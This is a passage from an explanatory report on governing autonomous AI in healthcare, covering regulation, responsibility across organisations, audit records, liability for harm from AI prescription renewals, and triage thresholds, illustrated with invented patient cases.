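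The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, but this did not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance by December on how to manage changes to AI devices after release. By spring 2027 it is to consult on which software counts as a device and in which class, and to publish a timetable for the rest, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). It committed only to "explore" staged authorisation. A health bill would let the government create a licensing system in which the MHRA assesses devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies, but later regulations would have to set the details.

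### Where there is nobody to do the checking

The European rules depend on a regulator to enforce them and a clinician who is available to take over. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, neither is guaranteed. By 2024 only seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had formal AI regulation, according to sources cited in an August 2026 paper by Brown and Yamoah. Brown and Yamoah attribute autonomy by default there to workflow pressure and poor infrastructure. Whoever makes a decision is usually accountable for it, so when no clinician reviews the AI's output, it is unclear who answers for a mistake and the patient "is left without recourse".

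In their account, Tanzanians screened for tuberculosis are not told that software read their X-ray or how often it makes mistakes, and they have no formal way to ask for a human reading. Patients in Zambia are in a similar position when software examines their eyes or lungs. In Ghana, some people's first contact with healthcare is a chatbot on their phone, and they may rely mainly on its advice to decide whether to see anyone.

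This claim is worded more confidently than the evidence supports. Brown and Yamoah relied on validation studies, policy documents and a deployment guide, and did not interview patients or observe clinics. They found no documented route for complaints or second readings, which is good reason to suspect that none exists, but nurses in some clinics may well explain the software and call a doctor when a patient objects. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about such systems, and they present their proposals as hypotheses to test.

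They propose three requirements. Patients should learn, in their own language, that a computer analysed their data and that they can request human review. Every system should allow that review before anyone acts on its output. Patients should also get a plain explanation of what the system found and why.

The second requirement is ambiguous. In places the paper describes review on request, but elsewhere it says that where review is missing, it should be made mandatory. Mandatory review would stop the software from acting autonomously in places that adopted it because they had no one to do the reviewing. In the earlier example of tuberculosis screening, enlarged to 10,000 people of whom 200 have the disease, the software flags 180 cases and wrongly clears 20. Without it, the X-rays would go unread and reveal no cases. Reading every X-ray, at three minutes each, would take 500 hours of radiologist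 time, which the programme doesn't have.

Review on request would take much less of the radiologist's time, but it would catch few of the missed cases. The software clears 7,860 people in this example. If one in 20 of them asked for a human reading, the radiologist would need about 20 hours and would find, on average, one of the 20 missed cases. People who have just been told they are clear rarely ask for a second opinion. Telling everyone to come back if the cough persists might catch more of the missed cases and would need no radiologist.

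The argument that the alternative to an AI reading is no reading at all is therefore strong against mandatory review, and Brown and Yamoah's own account of the shortages supports it. It does not count against disclosure, because even a clinic that cannot find a radiologist can have a health worker take a few seconds to tell the patient that a computer read the X-ray and sometimes misses disease.

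The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2021 tuberculosis guidelines say that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays for screening and triage in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. WHO's ethical guidance from the same year says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. The recommendation is compatible with this guidance for patients the software flags, who go on to a laboratory test, but harder to reconcile with it for patients the software clears. WHO also published a toolkit for setting the software's threshold locally, which lets a programme decide how many missed cases it will accept in exchange for fewer tests.

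When a chatbot advises someone to stay at home, no laboratory test checks that advice. WHO's 2024 guidance covers the general-purpose models that can power such chatbots. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve these models for use in health, and require independent audits after large-scale release. Many of the countries concerned have no regulator able to do this. Brown and Yamoah argue that health ministries and hospitals need not wait for one, since they can refuse to buy systems that lack disclosure and a route to human review. That could work for X-ray software but not for the Ghanaian chatbots, because patients use them through mobile networks and no hospital has to buy them. A government would have to set conditions for the network operators instead.

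## Who owes which duty when several organisations run one service?

Someone harmed by advice from a chatbot on a Ghanaian phone network might have to complain to the network operator, the company that built the chatbot or the supplier of the underlying AI model. Home monitoring can involve even more organisations. In this invented example, six of them share the care of a 74-year-old man with heart failure, who takes a diuretic to remove excess fluid. One company makes the scale he steps on each morning, and another supplies the foundation model that summarises his messages. A third builds the product that combines his weight with those summaries and can change his diuretic dose. A health system runs the service, a telehealth company employs the clinician who oversees it, and a pharmacy delivers the drug.

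On Friday the man weighs 2 kg more than usual, a sign of excess fluid, but his internet is down. The scale stores the reading and sends it on Monday, marked with the time of sending, as its manual says it will. Over the weekend he catches a stomach bug and loses the extra fluid and more. On Monday he feels too ill to weigh himself, and he types that he has been vomiting and is light-headed. The model's supplier updated it a week earlier, and the new version writes shorter summaries. It reduces his message to "feels unwell", so the developer's rule that escalates any mention of vomiting does not apply. The software finds a 2 kg gain and no warning sign, and doubles the diuretic, which the health system allows without prior approval. The telehealth clinician gets a notice showing the weight and the new dose, and has 24 hours to read it. The pharmacy finds nothing wrong with the prescription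 and delivers the tablets. By Tuesday morning, before the clinician has opened the notice, the man has fainted and broken his hip.

Every part met its specification. The scale was accurate, the new model had outscored the old one on the supplier's tests, the dose was within the permitted range, and the clinician still had time to read the notice. The harm came from two mismatches between the parts. The software treated a three-day-old weight as current, and the escalation rule depended on a detail that the new summaries left out. Either mismatch alone would have done no harm here, because the software would have had no reason to raise the dose with a current weight and would have escalated with a fuller summary.

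*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single organisation controls all of such a chain, and argues that placing every duty on one organisation would make it answer for things it cannot know about or control.

### Is anybody responsible?

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding someone responsible for a harm. The person must have known, or been in a position to know, what might happen, and had some power over it. When many people each contribute a little, it is hard to say who meets both conditions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum, one of those colleagues, had described it in computing in 1996. They say people also escape blame by treating errors as unavoidable bugs, by blaming the computer, and by selling software under terms that disclaim liability.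 In the example, the developer could call the missed message a bug, and the telehealth company could say that the software chose the dose. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe similar evasions in healthcare, where developers call their systems mere tools while deployers point to the vendors' promises of autonomy.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. Ordinarily, people who use a machine as its manual describes are responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns does not fit this arrangement, because neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

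Matthias's medical example is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to prevent false alarms, and Matthias thinks the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for the false alarms. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software is meant for places where no expert is available.

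The example is weaker support for a responsibility gap than Matthias suggests, because somebody chose to accept more false alarms and can be asked why. In the home-monitoring case, too, the model changed because its supplier decided to release a new version. The supplier could have warned the developer, who could have tested it. Much of the unpredictability in a shared service arises because one organisation has information that another lacks. A responsibility gap remains only where careful testing by every organisation would still have missed the fault.

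The wrong person can also get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human supervisor of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One case is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

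The telehealth clinician is in a similar position. An inquiry could find that the clinician was notified and did nothing, even though the notice left out the man's symptoms and may have been one of 150 that day. The man is also easy to blame because he skipped Monday's weighing, but in LaRocco and colleagues' survey, clinicians consistently assigned patients the least responsibility.

### Do those who chose the system answer for it?

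Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, because whoever decides to use an opaque system answers for what it does. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, explains that this reply depends on separating blame from answerability, which is the duty to explain oneself to the people harmed. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation. Likewise, a doctor whose software misses a skin cancer must account for having used it. She may have a good answer, for example that the software is more accurate than she is. Critics object that this assumes greater accuracy is enough, when patients may be entitled to something better, such as more of the doctor's time.

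Giubilini considers only cases in which a person makes the final decision, but suggests that similar points probably apply to a health system that runs a fully automated service. One way to test that suggestion is to apply it to the tuberculosis screening in Tanzania that Brown and Yamoah describe, where software can clear an X-ray that no person reads.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against it. If the same conditions apply to organisations, a programme that wrongly clears a woman with tuberculosis meets both, because it chose the software and took on a duty towards her when it offered to screen her. It would therefore be answerable even with no doctor involved. But this does the woman little good unless someone can demand an explanation. Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the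 political scientist Mark Bovens, describe accountability as a relationship in which a forum, such as a regulator or a patients' group, can question an organisation and may impose sanctions. Brown and Yamoah found no formal way for these patients to question a result, so the programme may never have to explain itself.

The reply is weaker for the Ghanaian chatbots, because no doctor or clinic chose them for the patient. If choosing to use a system were enough to make someone responsible, some of the responsibility would fall on the patient who opened the chat. The network operator chose to offer the service, but it is less clear that a phone company has a doctor's obligation to guard against a missed illness. In another of Kiener's examples, someone opens a door, breaks a vase behind it and owes no explanation, because people have no general duty to guard against hidden vases. A company that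 gives medical advice should not be excused on the same grounds, so where professional duties do not apply to it, a law or contract has to create them.

An organisation's choice of product can also become outdated when the product changes. The health system in the example chose a product built on the old model but ended up running the new one. Holding it responsible for that change is fair only if someone told it or it should have asked.

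Kiener concludes that when AI causes harm, many people are usually answerable for it. In one example, a self-driving car speeds up because its software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and it skids because its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software error nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner are each answerable for the whole crash, although one may have a stronger duty to explain it. The same reasoning applies to home monitoring, but it doesn't make the service safer. The man with the broken hip could receive six honest explanations, and the same fault could still injure someone else the following week. To prevent that, the organisations have to decide beforehand who does what.

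### Dividing the duties

Hospitals do not always decide who owes which duty. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of hospital AI, describes a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases. The review separates legal liability, which determines who pays compensation, from the duties of clinicians, hospitals and vendors.

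Iong argues that every use of clinical AI needs an identifiable person or organisation responsible for it, and that developers should keep a duty of oversight after the sale. *A Multidisciplinary Model for Risk Management and Detection of Ageist Bias* divides the work among provider, deployer and clinician. These roles are too few for the home-monitoring service, because they do not distinguish the product's developer from the suppliers of its parts, and they leave out the pharmacy.

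Responsibility requires both knowledge and control, which suggests dividing duties more finely. Each duty should go to an organisation with the power to carry it out, and anyone who has information needed for that duty should have to pass it to that organisation.

| Duty | Who holds it | What the others owe |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the service | Developer, for the complete product, including scale and model; health system, for its own patients and staff | Scale maker and model supplier disclose known limits and failures |
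| Set limits | A named clinician at the health system, within the range the developer has tested | Telehealth company states how many notices its clinicians can read properly |
| Train staff | Health system and telehealth company, each for its own staff | Developer supplies examples of typical errors |
| Watch for updates | Developer, which retests the product before accepting a new version | Model supplier and scale maker give notice and keep the old version available |
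| Receive complaints | Health system, through a single contact for patients | Everyone else forwards complaints the same day |
| Report incidents | Health system, for harm to its patients; developer, for faults that could affect other customers | Pharmacy and telehealth clinician report near misses |
| Stop the system | Telehealth clinician, for one patient; health system, for its own service; developer, for every customer | Pharmacy holds any prescriptions already sent |

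The health system has the most duties because it selected the service and is the organisation patients know. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 focus-group study, one healthcare provider argued that an organisation that installs a model and forgets about it is accountable if the model breaks six months later.

A small clinic may be unable to do all this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that deployers often have less technical skill than developers, even though they adapt the system to the setting where harm occurs. A clinic that cannot validate software itself could share the work with other clinics or pay an independent tester.

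The model supplier has few duties because it may know nothing about the patients, but the service depends on it to give notice when the model changes. The FDA's proposed files on foundation models would be voluntary, so the developer needs a contract that requires this notice. If the supplier refuses, the developer should use a model whose version it can control.

In the example, fulfilling either of two duties could have prevented the fall. If the developer had tested the complete product during an internet outage, it would have seen an old weight arrive as if it were new. If the supplier had given notice and the developer had rerun its test messages on the new model, the developer would have found that vomiting was missing from the summaries. The named clinician could also have helped by setting better limits, such as allowing the software to double a dose only on the basis of a weight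 taken that day. The pharmacist could have done little with the information available.

This is an easy test, because a careful developer could have found both faults in advance. Suppose instead that the new model drops details only when patients write in Polish, and the developer has no Polish test messages. The product would pass validation and the update check, and the first sign of trouble would be a complaint or an injury. The division of duties would then shorten the time patients were at risk, but it would not protect the first patients affected. The developer would at least have to explain why it had not tested the languages patients use.

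### Reporting incidents

Staff can report an incident only if they recognise it as one. The hospital that treats the man's hip will probably record an ordinary fall by an elderly patient with heart failure. If 50 health systems use the product and each has one such fall a year, none will notice a pattern, but someone who received all the reports would see 50 falls a year. Staff should therefore report any unexpected harm that closely follows an automated decision, without first having to show that the decision caused it.

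Near misses matter for the same reason. Another clinician who notices an outdated weight and corrects the dose protects that patient, but the fault remains in every other home. The developer is best placed to combine the reports, but it also has the most to lose from publicising them, so health systems should send copies to a regulator.

Even complete incident reports may not reveal a slow decline. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) point out that incident reporting was designed for distinct events, not gradual drift, and recommend mapping a system's chain of accountability. For home monitoring, the map would have to show who watches for decline as well as who receives reports.

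### What must a record contain?

After the man's fall, an investigator would need to reconstruct the decision to double his dose. The following entries would make that possible.

| Entry | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with times of measurement and arrival | A weight measured on Friday and received on Monday; the man's message in his own words |
| Version of each component | A model released one week earlier |
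| Confidence | High, because the software treated the weight as current |
| Rules triggered, and rules checked but not triggered | The weight rule applied; the vomiting rule did not |
| Handovers | A prescription sent to the pharmacy and a notice sent to the telehealth company |
| Person notified | The clinician's name, the exact content of the notice, and when the clinician opened it |

Each organisation's own log might look normal. The scale's log would show a reading stored and then sent, and the software's log would show a reading received on Monday. The error appears only when someone compares the two, so the organisations need a shared case number and synchronised clocks. Keeping a copy of the notice also protects the clinician, because it would show how little they could have known, whereas an entry with only the words "clinician notified" would invite blame.

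A model's own explanation of its decision is a poor substitute for this record. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, warn that such an explanation may omit the findings that led to the decision. Their system, Decision2Care, breaks the diagnosis of an emergency patient into multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, such as whether to order a particular test. For each question, it logs the patient information used, the probability of every option and the fixed rule that turned those probabilities into an action.

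A reviewer can then remove one piece of information and run the case again. When the researchers left out two blood tests used to detect pancreatitis, accuracy among patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points. Leaving out the imaging reports made no difference. The researchers also traced each of the system's four confident errors to a single imaging report. Such tests are better evidence of what drove a decision than a written justification, because they show what happens when the information changes.

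The detailed record may come with lower accuracy. On 546 past emergency admissions, Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of cases, while three versions of a language-model agent scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. More than half of the gap between Decision2Care and the two better versions came from one gallbladder disease. That weakness shrank when the researchers used a different underlying model, so the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. They have not yet tested the system prospectively. A choice among fixed options is also much easier to log than an open conversation with a patient.

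To rerun the home-monitoring case, an investigator would need both the old and the new version of the foundation model, which the supplier might have withdrawn. Even with the right version, a language model may word its summary differently the second time. The log should therefore contain the original summary and the name of the model version that produced it.

### Governance in published remote-monitoring systems

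Published descriptions of remote monitoring often leave out much more basic information. In *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, a review released in November 2026 ahead of publication, Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) examined papers on 93 systems. They looked for governance mechanisms such as human oversight, a way to override the system, or an audit trail, and did not count data protection alone as governance. They also classified each system by how closely its decisions were tied to action.

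| Level | What the system does | Systems | No identifiable governance mechanism, or too little information to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or passes on data, without supporting decisions | 4 | 1 |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends, while people decide on care | 67 | 20 |
| A2 | Prepares or triggers an action that a person must authorise or supervise | 14 | 1 |
| A3 | Acts within set rules without immediate human confirmation | 8 | 2 |

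The largest gap is therefore among systems that leave decisions about care to people, where 20 of 67 fall in the last column. These 20 include systems whose papers described no identifiable mechanism and systems whose papers gave too little detail for the reviewers to judge. Ragusa and colleagues caution that missing information does not prove that safeguards were missing. But one mechanism was enough to keep a system out of the last column, so the other 47 may still have left most of their duties unassigned.

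The software that doubled the man's diuretic would be at level A3. A finding of two in eight is weak evidence about such systems, since the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. The reviewers also rated each system's progress, from a design on paper to sustained use in real care. Only four had reached sustained use, all at level A1, so the review could not examine how organisations divide duties once an autonomous monitoring service is routine.

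Systems at level A2 had the best record, with only one of 14 lacking the information. Ragusa and colleagues suggest this may be because designers of a system that waits for authorisation have to specify how someone gives it.

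## Who pays when a patient is harmed?

A good record of a decision can explain an injury, but to be compensated, a patient usually has to prove a legal claim against a particular person or company. This is harder when no clinician made the decision.

In an invented case, a 71-year-old American woman takes the blood thinner apixaban. Her stools have been black for two weeks, but she does not recognise this as a sign of bleeding in the gut. She asks a telehealth company's chatbot to renew her prescription. The chatbot's developer, a separate firm, instructed it to ask about side effects, including bleeding. The underlying foundation model, supplied by a third company, shortens this to "Any problems with your medicine?" and she answers no. The software renews the drug for 90 days in the name of a physician who never sees the request. Three weeks later, while taking tablets from the new bottle,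 she has a severe haemorrhage. She survives, with $200,000 in medical bills and lost earnings.

### What she has to prove

Most claims about medical care are for negligence, which is carelessness that harms someone to whom the careless person owed a duty. According to *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* (Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues, 2024), a patient must establish that she was harmed, that someone breached the standard of care, and that the breach caused the harm.

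The harm is obvious, but causation would be difficult to prove whomever she sued, because apixaban can cause bleeding even when everyone is careful. Suppose there was an 80% chance that a direct question would have led her to mention the black stools, a 90% chance that a clinician who heard about them would have acted, and a 65% chance that acting would have prevented the haemorrhage. The chance that the question would have prevented the haemorrhage is then 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.65, or about 47%. A court that requires more than 50% should reject her claim, even though each step was more likely than not. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of avoiding harm, so she might recover part of her damages there.

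### The physician named on the prescription

If the physician had approved the renewal beforehand, the claim would be fairly conventional. A competent physician might have noticed that the transcript contained no question about bleeding. Terranova and colleagues assign errors of this kind, including passive acceptance of a wrong AI output, to the physician, the healthcare facility or both. The physician's best defence would be that many competent colleagues renew prescriptions from a queue with no more information.

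Without prior approval, she may still show that the physician owed her a duty. Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, each Utah renewal "constitutes the practice of medicine" by the named physician, whether or not that physician reviews it. She would find it much harder to identify what the physician did carelessly. She could argue that no careful doctor would allow thousands of renewals in their name without checking how the software asks about bleeding. That argument probably fails if the physician had checked the developer's instructions, because those instructions included the question.

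Review after the fact, as in the second phase of Doctronic's pilot, creates a different claim. A physician who read the woman's transcript the next day would have had almost three weeks to call her. If clinicians check only a random 10% of renewals, there is a 90% chance that no clinician read her transcript.

Utah has promised not to discipline Doctronic's named prescribers, but that promise does not protect them from patients' lawsuits, so a physician could be sued over a decision they never saw.

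### The company that ran the service

Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If an employed physician had carelessly approved the renewal, the woman could claim against the telehealth company on that basis. Many such companies hire physicians as contractors, which makes the claim harder. Some courts still allow it if the patient reasonably believed the physician worked for the company.

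Vicarious liability requires a negligent person, and software is not legally a person. Iong describes two ways around this: a court could treat the AI as an employee, or it could hold that a healthcare provider can never delegate its duty of safe care to a machine. Either would help the woman, but she could not be sure that a court would adopt one. Michelle Mello of Stanford said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. The courts had not settled the point, mostly because nobody had brought a case that raised it.

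She could instead try to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the software. Since May 2026, when Utah's AI office proposed asking specific questions about bleeding before each refill of drugs like apixaban, a company would struggle to argue that nobody foresaw the danger. But if the company had read 300 transcripts before launch and found the bleeding questions in all of them, a court could reasonably decide that it had been careful, and the woman would receive nothing from the company.

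### Can software meet or breach a clinician's standard?

Her claim would be simpler if a court judged the software directly, by asking whether a competent clinician renewing apixaban would have asked about bleeding. The court would not have to decide whether the software had knowledge or intent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took a similar view of Doctronic. It wrote that the company was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes conventional practices to malpractice claims. According to Holland & Knight, the state's three agreements of October 2026 also leave the professional standard of care unchanged.

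The negligence standard was made for people and excuses many of their mistakes. A doctor can misjudge a hard case without being negligent, partly because tired people miss things. Software does not tire, and asking another question takes almost no time or resources, so excusing its mistakes for the same reason would be too lenient. Ordinary practice can also be undemanding, since a clinician working through a queue may not ask about bleeding either. In other respects the standard is too strict for a chatbot, which cannot see that a patient looks pale.

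The standard expected of a clinician is therefore a sensible minimum for what the software asks and does, but it is a poor guide to whether a company should have built the software differently, which is the main concern of product liability.

### The developer

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In many American states, a patient who blames the design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The woman has a good candidate in a fixed rule that blocks any apixaban renewal until the patient has answered a question about bleeding. She could also claim that the developer failed to warn users that the chatbot sometimes merges questions.

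Removing the clinician helps her because makers of drugs and devices can often defend a failure-to-warn claim by showing that they warned the doctor, and here no doctor stood between the product and the patient. The developer could still argue that the telehealth company had changed the settings, or that its software is a service and not a product. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Iong adds that if a system has learned from new data since its sale, its developer may deny responsibility for what it learned.

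There are few precedents. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim brought on behalf of a patient who suffered brain damage after surgery, allegedly because the design of a hospital's ordering software led to a gap in monitoring. Clinicians were using that software, so the case does not establish how courts would treat a program that acts alone.

### The foundation-model supplier

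The company that supplied the model is the possible defendant furthest removed from the patient. As the maker of a component, it would generally be liable only if the model itself was defective or if the company was substantially involved in integrating it into the product. A general-purpose model that sometimes shortens a question is not obviously defective, and the supplier would argue that the developer should have tested for this.

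A lawsuit outside medicine suggests that such claims are possible. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot's maker, along with a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company was liable.

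### What Doctronic's customers agreed to

A company can also try to limit its liability by contract. When Utah's AI office reviewed Doctronic's terms in May 2026, it found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the same section, Doctronic denied that its service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

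Such a cap almost removes the financial reason to prevent harm. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a $200,000 loss like the woman's, full liability would cost the company an average of $20 per renewal, five times its fee, and the cap would reduce that to two cents.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not protect the company from such claims, and Holland & Knight reports that the three October agreements do not either. Doctronic also agreed to hold the AI office and the licensing division harmless from claims arising out of its work, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. But the company's own terms could still take away the legal remedies that the agreement preserves for patients. The office therefore proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and lift the damages cap for them.

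By late June, Doctronic had revised its *Terms of Service* to recognise a physician–patient relationship for Utah renewals and exempt them from the $200 cap. The revision also limited several older restrictions to the company's free chatbot. One forbids users to rely on the service without a physician's prompt review, which would make little sense for a service meant to work without that review. Another excludes emergencies involving bleeding, and the company could otherwise have cited this exclusion against a patient like the woman.

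The November version keeps these changes but still caps Doctronic's total liability for Utah renewals at the amount of the relevant insurance, which the terms do not specify. The cap matters because software can repeat an error. Suppose the policy paid at most $1 million in total, and the software failed to ask ten patients the same question, causing each of them $200,000 in losses. If the limit applied to all ten claims combined, the patients would recover half their losses. The terms also still exclude "consequential" damages, which the company might argue include some lost earnings, though Doctronic acknowledges in the terms that the law may not allow every limit.

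Patients must also take most disputes to private arbitration individually, unless they opt out in writing within 30 days. An arbitrator could award the woman a fair sum, but the decision would not bind courts in later cases. If other companies use similar clauses, the question Mello raised may still not reach the courts.

Public Citizen complained in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. Doctronic's new terms only partly address this complaint, because the company no longer disclaims malpractice for these renewals but describes each renewal as the medical practice of a physician who may not have seen it.

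Consumer law offers a narrower route. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2025 Utah statute, S.B. 226, confirms that companies are liable for consumer protection violations involving AI. That would help a patient misled by false advertising, but the woman's complaint is about a missing question.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has made it easier to claim against developers. Member states must apply its revised Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a patient's phone or on a distant server. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The maker of a defective component, which may include a foundation-model supplier, can also be liable. No contract can exclude or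 cap this liability.

Software cannot lawfully issue the prescription in Europe, so no patient there could bring exactly the woman's case. But suppose an app wrongly told her it was safe to keep taking apixaban. Once she presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant material, such as test results and logs. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the app was defective.

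The directive eases proof in two other situations. If the app is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption, and might still win with solid evidence for the 47% estimate above. Without that evidence, the developer might lose in Europe, though the woman would lose in most American courts.

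These rules generally do not cover a hospital that only uses the software. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims easier to prove, including some against organisations that use AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so patients who sue a hospital still depend on national law. This is a substantial gap because hospitals choose the software and decide who supervises it.

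### Who should pay?

The American Medical Association (AMA) would put most of the liability on developers. Under AMA policies reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept" liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry suitable insurance. Physicians would not be liable for problems they had no reason to know about. If an organisation requires clinicians to use AI and this prevents them from reducing the risk, the organisation would be liable instead.

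This gives the developer a strong reason to fix the missing question, which it can do for every customer at once. But developers do not control everything. A telehealth company that switched off a bleeding alert should not be able to make the developer pay for the resulting harm. A small developer may also go bankrupt after one bad update. And the American Medical Association (AMA) represents the physicians whose liability its policy would reduce. According to its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the AMA "strongly opposed" new physician liability for the use of AI when a federal agency made physicians responsible for tackling discriminatory algorithms.

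Iong would make the organisation that deploys an autonomous system pay for harm caused by the system's clinical actions, even if the organisation was not at fault, and would require insurance to cover this. Developers would remain liable for defects. The woman would then know whom to claim against, and the telehealth company would have a reason to vet the software and keep checking it. Iong concedes that hospitals might avoid useful AI as a result.

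Deciding which injuries count is also difficult. In the main trial of apixaban, about 2% of patients taking the drug had a major bleed each year. A service with 10,000 such patients should therefore expect around 200 major bleeds a year even if every renewal is sound. A company that had to pay for all of them would be insuring patients against the drug itself, and would probably stop renewing it. The rule therefore needs to be limited to injuries that better care would have avoided, which brings back some of the dispute about causation.

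Insurance makes payment more likely under any of these rules. Marketplace reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that such cover may influence how courts assign responsibility. An insurer can also require safeguards or charge careless companies more, but it has to know the risk to do this well. If each harmful prescription renewal leads to a $200,000 loss, the expected cost per renewal is $20 when one in 10,000 causes harm and 20 cents when one in a million does. A pilot with a few hundred patients is too small to distinguish between those rates.

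A no-fault fund would spare patients from proving negligence or a defect. New Zealand compensates many treatment injuries this way, and the United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. A similar levy on AI renewals could pay the woman sooner and make companies less afraid to report errors. But if every company paid the same levy, a careless one would have little financial reason to improve. The fund would still have to decide whether the renewal contributed to her haemorrhage.

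The deployer of an autonomous system should probably pay first for avoidable injuries and then recover the money from whoever caused the fault. The woman chose the telehealth company and may never have heard of the developer or the model supplier. Unlike her, the company can insist on access to the developer's logs before it signs a contract, and can refuse to offer renewals if neither will share the cost of their mistakes. A small clinic may lack that bargaining power, so it would need compulsory insurance or a shared fund behind it.

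## How are patients protected when AI controls access to care?

Liability law helps only patients who know that something went wrong. If a symptom checker tells a man with a slow internal bleed to wait two weeks, or an insurer stops paying for his rehabilitation, he may never learn that software influenced the decision or that it was a mistake. Software can control access to care during triage, which determines how soon patients get attention and from whom, and during coverage review, which determines whether an insurer will pay for treatment.

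### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Under-triage means treating an urgent case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means the reverse. Suppose software sorts 10,000 people who contact a health service, 100 of whom have emergencies. At 95% sensitivity, it sends 95 of those 100 to urgent care and misses five. At 90% specificity, it also sends 990 of the other 9,900 people there. Urgent care staff then see 1,085 patients, of whom only about one in 11 has an emergency.

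The health service can reduce either error by changing the risk score at which the software sends someone to urgent care. The figures in the first and last rows are invented to show the effect.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | Others sent to urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99% | 80% | 1 | 1,980 |
| Original | 95% | 90% | 5 | 990 |
| Strict | 85% | 97% | 15 | 297 |

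Catching more emergencies also means sending more people to urgent care unnecessarily, because emergencies and minor complaints can look alike. A heart attack and heartburn may both begin as pressure in the chest and get similar scores. Moving from the original threshold to the cautious one sends another 994 people to urgent care, only four of whom have emergencies. To reduce both errors at once, the software must get better at telling these cases apart or have more information, such as the answer to a follow-up question.

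The cautious threshold isn't always safer. If all these contacts arrive on one day and the urgent-care clinic can see 1,200 people, it can handle everyone sent under the original threshold. Under the cautious threshold, it would receive 2,079 people, and the 99 with real emergencies would wait in a much longer queue. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites evidence linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes.

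### Triage in general practice

In England, patients sent 8.3 million online requests to general practices in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, and software increasingly sorts them. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies that had tested such software prospectively on real patients. They found four, all of tools that follow fixed rules. No qualifying study tested a language model or any other machine-learning system.

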